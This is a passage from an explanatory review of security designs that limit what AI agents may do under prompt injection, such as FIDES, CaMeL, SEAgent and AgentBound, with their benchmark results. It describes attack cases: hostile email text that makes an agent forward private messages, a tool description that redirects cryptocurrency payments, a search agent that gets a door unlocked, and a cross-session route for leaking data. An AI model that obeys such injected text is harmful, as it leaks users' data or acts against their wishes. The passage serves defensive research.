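The study is good evidence that general-purpose file protections and detectors can't make this distinction well. The exact rates are less informative, because they come from one small agent on Linux and only 20 different normal tasks. Chen and colleagues expect the same trade-off on Windows and macOS, though with different figures. They suggest treating updates to an agent's files as a separate security decision, for example by routing them through a trusted program.

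### What separate identities and logs add

If an agent runs under its user's account, the system may record its actions as the user's. If the agent has its own account, an employer investigating a deleted folder could see that the agent deleted it, then disable the agent's account without locking out the employee.

In documentation from December 2025, Microsoft set the goal of making every action by an agent observable and distinguishable from the user's. It also said Windows should be able to verify agents' actions with an audit log that reveals tampering. This was a design principle, not an announced feature. In June 2026, Microsoft said that session isolation would attribute all activity in a container to the agent's own identity. It made no such promise for process isolation, which runs within the user's environment.

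On a Mac with the November beta, a list in the menu bar shows which apps have Full Disk Access. This helps users notice a permission they had forgotten, but the list doesn't show which files an agent has opened.

A log also can't easily show why an agent acted. Chen and colleagues compared 21 attacks with 21 normal runs of the same tasks. The system's records identified the changed file and the agent responsible in all 42 runs. In 13 of the attacks, the hostile text came from a file. The records linked reading that file to the later change in 12 of those attacks, but they showed the same kind of link in all 13 matching normal runs. In the other eight attacks, the text came through a message or the network, so the records had no file to link to the change.

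If Lisa's email led an agent to forward private messages, a good log could show which messages it forwarded and when. The log might also show that the agent had read Lisa's email and 20 others shortly beforehand. The investigator would still have to read those emails to find the hostile instruction, and would need copies if the agent had deleted them. Like the backups, the log and those copies would have to be stored where the agent couldn't change them.

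## Can permission follow the task and the data instead of the app?

Researchers have built prototypes that base permission on the task and the data. Some limit an agent's permissions to what the current task needs. Others label data and check the labels before each call, or apply fixed rules to the whole path a request takes through several agents and tools. These prototypes block many attacks that sandboxes and ordinary permissions miss, but they usually prevent the agent from finishing some legitimate tasks, and someone still has to write the rules.

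### Permissions that last for one task

*Who Grants the Agent Power?* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes AgentSentry, which ties a phone agent's permissions to the user's task. In the paper's example, the user asks the agent to sign up for an app and get the verification code from an email. The email also contains an instruction to forward private messages to an attacker.

AgentSentry turns the user's request into a structured description of the task and builds a temporary policy from prepared templates. Each rule specifies an agent, a resource, an operation and the task it belongs to. For the sign-up, the agent may briefly read emails from the app's domain, but no rule lets it send any. A separate component intercepts every action and blocks whatever the policy doesn't explicitly allow. The permissions expire when the task ends.

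A policy like this would let an agent search for Lisa's recipe and add items to the shopping list, but not forward the mailbox, no matter how persuasive the hostile text was. Like approval of a whole plan, it wouldn't stop the agent from adding the forty lemons.

On an Android emulator, AgentSentry blocked the forwarding and the agent completed the sign-up. This was a single demonstration, so it doesn't show how often AgentSentry would block something the user wanted. Someone also has to prepare a template for each kind of task in advance.

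### Permissions that a tool declares

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) limits MCP servers instead of the agent. A developer lists the capabilities their server needs, such as reading files or using the network, in a manifest modelled on Android's permissions. When the agent starts the server, the user approves the details, such as one folder or one web address. The server then runs in its own container, which blocks everything else.

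This would stop one server from using folders approved for another, which the Windows preview allows. But a permission still belongs to a program and lasts as long as the server runs, so it may cover many tasks.

Developers may not bother to write manifests, so Bühler and colleagues used language models to draft them from each server's code. They sent drafts to the maintainers of 96 popular servers. Most never replied, but 17 accepted the draft and 4 rejected it. Two of the researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers, and the drafts agreed with theirs on 96.5% of the individual capabilities. Most differences were omissions, which would tend to break a feature rather than expose data. The developers of these servers had no apparent reason to deceive anyone. A hostile developer could write code comments to mislead the model, or declare more capabilities than the server needs and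 hope that the user approves them.

The researchers then ran 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. AgentBound stopped all the attacks in eight of them, some in a ninth, and none in the other five. It succeeded when a server tried to reach a file, command or web address outside its limits. It failed against a time server whose tool description contained instructions for the agent to redirect cryptocurrency payments made through a different server, because the time server itself did nothing forbidden. The container added less than a millisecond to each operation and a few hundred milliseconds when a server started.

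### Limits on combinations of actions

An agent allowed to read confidential documents and send email can leak the documents without exceeding either permission. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proposes a system that records what an agent has done in a session and blocks any action that would complete a forbidden combination.

Each agent's scope has four parts: the resources *R* it may use, the types of action *A* it may take, the classes of data *D* it may handle, and the combinations *X* it may not carry out. If an agent with scope 1 hands part of its job to an agent whose role has scope 2, the second agent gets

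(*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂)

The delegate therefore never has more access than the agent that delegated the work, and it inherits all of that agent's prohibitions. IPC Inspection narrowed Android apps' permissions in much the same way.

A security team writes the forbidden combinations once for each field of work. In the fields Muruaga tested, three to nine pairs were enough, plus up to eight longer sequences. Whoever starts the session declares the task, including the resources and actions it may involve, and the agent can't change this declaration. A gateway outside the model then makes six checks before each action:

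- The agent has a verified identity.
- The action is within its scope, completes no forbidden combination and stays within set budgets.
- The request belongs to this session and the current policy.
- Any high-impact action has a single-use approval for those exact values.
- The gateway can record the action.
- The action fits the declared task.

Muruaga tested the gateway on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and Slack tasks. The test inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one, so the results didn't depend on whether the model resisted the attack. Without the gateway, 75% to 100% of attempts to send data out succeeded, depending on the type of task, and none succeeded with it. The success rate for destructive actions fell from 38.6% to 4.0%, and for manipulation, such as creating false calendar entries, from 90.5% to 12.1%. Most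 of the attacks that still worked used the same type of action as the user's task.

Harmful single actions were much harder to stop. On another benchmark, InjecAgent, the gateway blocked all 544 attempts to steal data but only about 40% of 510 attempts to cause direct harm. The protection also depends on the list of combinations being complete. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list, the success rate for data theft rose from zero to 39.9%.

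The share of AgentDojo tasks completed under attack fell by 13.9 percentage points when the gateway refused all actions that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person approved them. The gateway also doesn't track combinations of actions across sessions, so an attacker could get the agent to copy a document into a harmless-looking note in one session, then send the note in the next.

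### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow control labels data by source and sensitivity, and checks the labels before a program uses or sends the data. The source label records whether the data is trusted. The sensitivity label can be "public" or "secret", but it is more useful as a list of people who may read the data.

When a program combines two pieces of data, *x* and *y*, the result *z* is trusted only if both were trusted, and its permitted readers are those allowed to read both:

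readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

If only the user and Lisa may read an email, and only the user and their employer may read a calendar entry, then only the user may read a summary of both.

Labels are harder to track through a language model, because nobody can yet say precisely which parts of the context influenced its output. The cautious assumption is that all of them did, so everything a model writes after reading one email from a stranger counts as untrusted.

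Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present FIDES, an agent designed at Microsoft that applies two tests before a call:

- **Trust:** the decision to make the call must come only from trusted data, and so must any argument that the policy treats as critical, such as a recipient's address.
- **Clearance:** everyone who will receive the data must be allowed to read it.

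A platform can require a call that sends data to pass both tests, but in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) let the call go ahead if it passes either one. Under their rule, a user can deliberately share a private file with someone new, because the decision came from the user.

### The recipe request, step by step

Once a simple agent's model read Lisa's email, every later decision would count as untrusted, including the decision to add ingredients to the list. FIDES avoids this by using two models, an arrangement Willison proposed in 2023.

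1. The planning model reads the user's request, which is trusted, and calls the email search.
2. The runtime stores Lisa's message in a variable, a named container. The planning model sees the name but not the text.
3. The planning model asks a second model, which has no tools, to extract the ingredients. The runtime stores the answer in another variable.
4. The planning model calls the shopping-list function with that variable. The runtime checks the labels, then fills in the ingredients.

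The table compares this call with an attempt to send the user's mailbox to an address found in the email. It assumes that the shopping list accepts items from untrusted sources and that only the user can see it.

| | Add the ingredients to the list | Send the mailbox to the address in the email |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the decision | The user's request (trusted) | Lisa's email (untrusted) |
| Critical argument | The choice of list, from the user (trusted) | The recipient's address, from the email (untrusted) |
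| Who may read the data | The user and Lisa | The user |
| Who would receive it | The user | A stranger |
| Result | Allowed | Refused by both tests |

The planning model would probably never propose the second call, because it doesn't see the email. If it did read the text, the check would still block the call. The hostile text could cause the second model to return forty lemons, and the labels wouldn't prevent that because the list accepts untrusted items.

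Labels would also cover both replies and the data that an app passes on, the two gaps in IPC Inspection. In the MobiBound refund example, the shopping app isn't a permitted reader of the user's bank balance, and the demand for the balance comes from the app's own page, so both tests should block its release.

This conclusion follows from the rules, not from an experiment. FIDES assumes that tool descriptions are trustworthy, so a hostile app could still mislead the planning model by the way it describes its tools. FIDES also doesn't hide which tools the agent calls or in what order, so an observer might learn something from the sequence.

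### From CaMeL to later designs

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues developed CaMeL, another early system of this kind, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Its planning model turns the user's request into a short program before it reads any outside content. As *SPA* (2026) explains, CaMeL tags each value with its source and permitted recipients, and each tool has its own rules for checking these tags.

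CaMeL's plan can't depend on what the tools return, which rules out requests such as "do everything on my to-do list". FIDES is more flexible because its planning model can choose to read a variable, but doing so makes the context untrusted, which bars the model from many actions. The second model can also return a restricted type of answer. A yes or no carries only one bit, so a policy might accept one from an untrusted email even when a whole sentence would be unsafe.

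FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo when its policy checks were on. It completed 8% more tasks than a simpler agent under the same kind of checks when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1. But Kolluri and colleagues report that such defences had reduced task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30% compared with unprotected agents.

They also argue that this comparison is unfair. An unprotected agent needs a person to approve every risky action if it is to be safe, while a labelled agent can carry out many of them alone. They measured how many tasks agents based on o3-mini completed without any approval:

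| Agent | Tasks completed without approval |
|---|---|
| No labels, every consequential action needs approval | 24.3% |
| Labels only | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | 59.1% |

PRUDENTIA builds on FIDES. It gives the planning model the rules, so the model can avoid steps that would be refused. It can also prompt the user to endorse a whole piece of data. If an email contains a to-do list with ten jobs, the user can declare the email trustworthy once instead of approving ten separate actions.

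Trusting an email from the moment a user endorses it saves effort, but it makes one careless endorsement more dangerous, because any hostile instruction in the email is trusted too. Kolluri and colleagues assume that people would reject any harmful request they were asked to approve, but the volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study often failed to do so.

Later systems have recovered more of the lost usefulness. The agent in *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) lets a secondary model use tools even after reading untrusted text, within limits set by the labels. It completed roughly twice as many tasks as CaMeL with policies in force, though only on AgentDojo's Slack tasks.

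One remaining problem is that restrictive labels spread. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that every piece of data may end up with every label, which would make the labels useless. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs contributed to a call and drops the labels of the others. Under rules like those of FIDES, it let through none of 34 attack calls. This is encouraging, but a sample that small is compatible with a true rate of up to about 8%, and attackers could try to fool the estimate. Speed is another problem. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) finds that many information-flow methods add substantial running time, which matters for an assistant that people expect to answer at once.

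### Fixed rules for chains of agents and tools

In mandatory access control, a central policy decides what programs may do, and the programs can't change it. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, apply this to agents with a system called SEAgent. They define privilege escalation broadly, as any action beyond the minimum needed for the user's request, and identify five kinds:

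- A malicious user gives the agent hostile instructions directly.
- Hostile text reaches the agent in a tool's result.
- Hostile text sits in a database that the agent searches for background information.
- One agent gets another, more powerful agent to act for it, as a confused deputy.
- An untrusted agent makes unauthorised calls itself.

Their main example involves a smart lock. A user installs a web browser app from an outside developer, and the app includes a search agent with hidden hostile instructions. The search agent can't operate the lock itself, but when the user searches for something, it sends a message asking for the front door to be unlocked, and the user's trusted lock agent unlocks it.

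SEAgent records each exchange in a graph, which here contains a path from the search agent to the lock agent to the unlocking tool. SEAgent had already labelled the search agent as unverified and the unlocking tool as highly sensitive. It blocks the call because one of its rules forbids a path of any length from an unverified agent to a tool above low sensitivity. A check on the caller alone would have covered only the lock agent, which is trusted.

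The same approach would handle the recipe request fairly well. Email comes from outside, so SEAgent would treat it as unfiltered. Its rules stop unfiltered content from leading to changes of moderate or high sensitivity, but adding an item to a shopping list would probably rate as low. If the user also asked the agent to put the dinner in their calendar, and the calendar rated as moderate, SEAgent would refuse. Another rule stops the agent from emailing anything after it has read highly sensitive personal data. This protects the mailbox but would also prevent a user from sending their own bank statement to their accountant. The policy's author can have SEAgent ask the user instead of refusing.

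When no rule matches a call, SEAgent allows it and AgentSentry refuses it. SEAgent is therefore less likely to block an unusual task, but a missing rule leaves the user unprotected.

### How well SEAgent worked

On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent in 39.1% of cases and never against SEAgent. On an extended version of InjecAgent, SEAgent reduced success rates to zero, from between 7% and 80% depending on the attack. These benchmarks cover hostile text in tool results and databases. Ji and colleagues used only case studies to test the two kinds of attack that involve other agents. They didn't run an experiment on malicious users, because SEAgent keeps each user's history separate.

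Muruaga also built a simplified imitation of SEAgent that tracked only how sensitive data was, and it let through 59.2% of InjecAgent's direct-harm attacks. SEAgent's better result therefore probably depends heavily on its labels for untrusted sources, and on someone assigning them correctly. Ji and colleagues had a model propose the labels and a person check them.

Ji and colleagues tested ordinary tasks with API-Bank, a benchmark of 214 tasks and 52 tools. When each task was a single request, SEAgent did slightly better than the unprotected agent on tasks with one tool or with three or more, and worse on tasks with two. It raised only two false alarms, both after the agent had consulted Wikipedia. Ji and colleagues say that labelling Wikipedia as trusted would prevent these, but anyone can edit Wikipedia, so the label would also give attackers a way in.

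SEAgent has a memory component that carries information from one request to the next. With memory on, SEAgent averaged 68.3% correctness, compared with 73.0% for the unprotected agent. On tasks with two tools, like the recipe request, SEAgent scored only 50.0%, compared with 74.4%. SEAgent did better on tasks with three or more tools, so the two-tool result may be partly chance, but it deserves a larger test.

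Checking the rules took 3 to 6 milliseconds on average. The memory component increased the time for a one-tool task from 1.8 to 5.8 seconds and the text processed by about a third. In longer tasks with several agents, it reduced the text processed by 32% to 39%, but Ji and colleagues ran those tasks without labels or rules.

### Security gained and usefulness lost

These figures come from different models, attacks and tasks, so they can't rank the systems.

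| System | Effect on attacks | Effect on ordinary work |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSentry | Blocked the one attack demonstrated | Completed the one task demonstrated |
| AgentBound | Stopped the attacks in 8 of 14 servers, and some in a ninth | Under 1 millisecond per operation; task completion not measured |
| Muruaga's session limits | Data sent out on AgentDojo: from 75–100% to 0%; direct harm on InjecAgent: from 100% to 60.4% | 13.9 points fewer AgentDojo tasks, or 8.6 with simulated approvals |
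| FIDES | Stopped all AgentDojo injections | Up to 30% fewer tasks for defences of this type |
| PRUDENTIA | On simulated websites: from 14.6–61.1% to 0% | Completed as many tasks or more on those sites, without approvals |
| SEAgent | AgentDojo: from 39.1% to 0% | API-Bank correctness with memory: from 73.0% to 68.3% |

PRUDENTIA's result on websites is unusually good because the agent only had to post a comment or upvote a post, and neither task required reading untrusted text. SEAgent's two figures come from different benchmarks, so they don't show how many AgentDojo tasks its rules would have blocked.

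An attack success rate of zero is also weaker evidence of security when a rule forbids what the benchmark's attacks have in common. Ji and colleagues got past CaMeL's fixed plan when the user wanted the agent to act on untrusted data. In their example, a homeowner asked the agent to let their daughter in, using an ID from a recent message. CaMeL planned the right steps, but hostile text in the message replaced the ID, and a stranger got access. A rule accepting IDs only from trusted sources would have prevented this, but it would also have blocked the homeowner's real request.

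### Who can write the policy?

Even the recipe request doesn't determine a precise policy. Lisa might have sent a link to the recipe instead of the text. If the policy forbids opening web pages, the agent can't get the recipe. If it allows any address, an attacker can make the agent leak private data by opening a web address that contains it. The request doesn't mention links, and the user probably hasn't thought about them.

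A model could write the policy, but if it reads the email first, the email can influence what it writes. Reading only the request avoids this risk, but then the model doesn't know about the link and has to guess. In MobiBound's tests, checking that permissions and data transfers stayed within the task still left a success rate of about 66%, which shows how hard this is to judge during a task.

The safest approach is to fix the policy before the agent reads anything from outside. AgentSentry's templates, CaMeL's plans and Muruaga's declared tasks all do this, but they fail when the task turns out differently than expected. Human-written policies block more attacks than model-written ones, but phone owners won't write a policy for every request. For Progent, a similar system that limits tool calls, Muruaga cites attack success rates of 1.0% on AgentDojo and 3.9% on another benchmark when a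 model wrote the policies, and zero when people wrote them.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) suggests authorising the work in stages. The agent first gets permission to find out what the task requires, which often takes less access than doing it. If it then needs more access, it asks for that separately. In the recipe example, it could read Lisa's email, find the link and ask to open that one page. The paper also proposes reusing an approval for later calls that the original decision covers, which would reduce the number of prompts.

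Progent has a related safeguard that uses a solver, a program that checks logical statements, to determine whether a proposed policy change would narrow or widen the agent's permissions. Progent applies narrower policies automatically but requires approval for wider ones. A misled model could therefore make the policy too strict, but it couldn't give the agent new permissions without someone's approval.

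Christodorescu and colleagues suggest a policy assistant that talks to the user to fill gaps in a request. This would help with the link, which most people could decide about in a few seconds. It would work less well if the assistant asked about every gap. Yan's study suggests that setting rules in advance doesn't make people stricter.

General rules like SEAgent's avoid the problem because they don't depend on the task. They suit actions that an agent should rarely take after reading a stranger's text, such as unlocking a door. For common actions such as sending a message, a general rule has to be either too loose or too strict.

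### What operating systems have adopted

As of late 2026, no major operating system appears to have adopted task-based permissions or information-flow labels. Windows comes closest to AgentBound, because contained MCP servers must declare which folders they need and developers can write policies for Microsoft's new containers. FIDES came from Microsoft, but the company's documentation for the Windows proxy describes checks on the agent's identity and permissions, not on where the data in a call came from.

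If Apple's risk assessment includes whether Siri has read outside text, it works like a single source label for the whole conversation. Android's documented checks for AppFunctions cover the caller, the app and the function.

An operating system could add labels, but it would have trouble keeping them precise. Android handles Gemini's calls to the email search and then the shopping list, but it has no access to what Gemini does between them. It would have to treat everything Gemini had read as an influence on the second call, so the labels would spread quickly. The agent's own runtime could track the labels more closely, as FIDES does. Google could build this into Gemini, but for rival assistants it would have to trust their developers' labels or test them during certification.

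Research on information-flow control is moving closer to the operating system. *Flowsh* (2026) applies it to the command shell, through which coding agents run most of their commands. For this to work on phones, app developers would also have to mark which parts of a result came from outsiders. An email app could do this easily because it already records who sent each message, but a timer app would have to start recording where its data came from.
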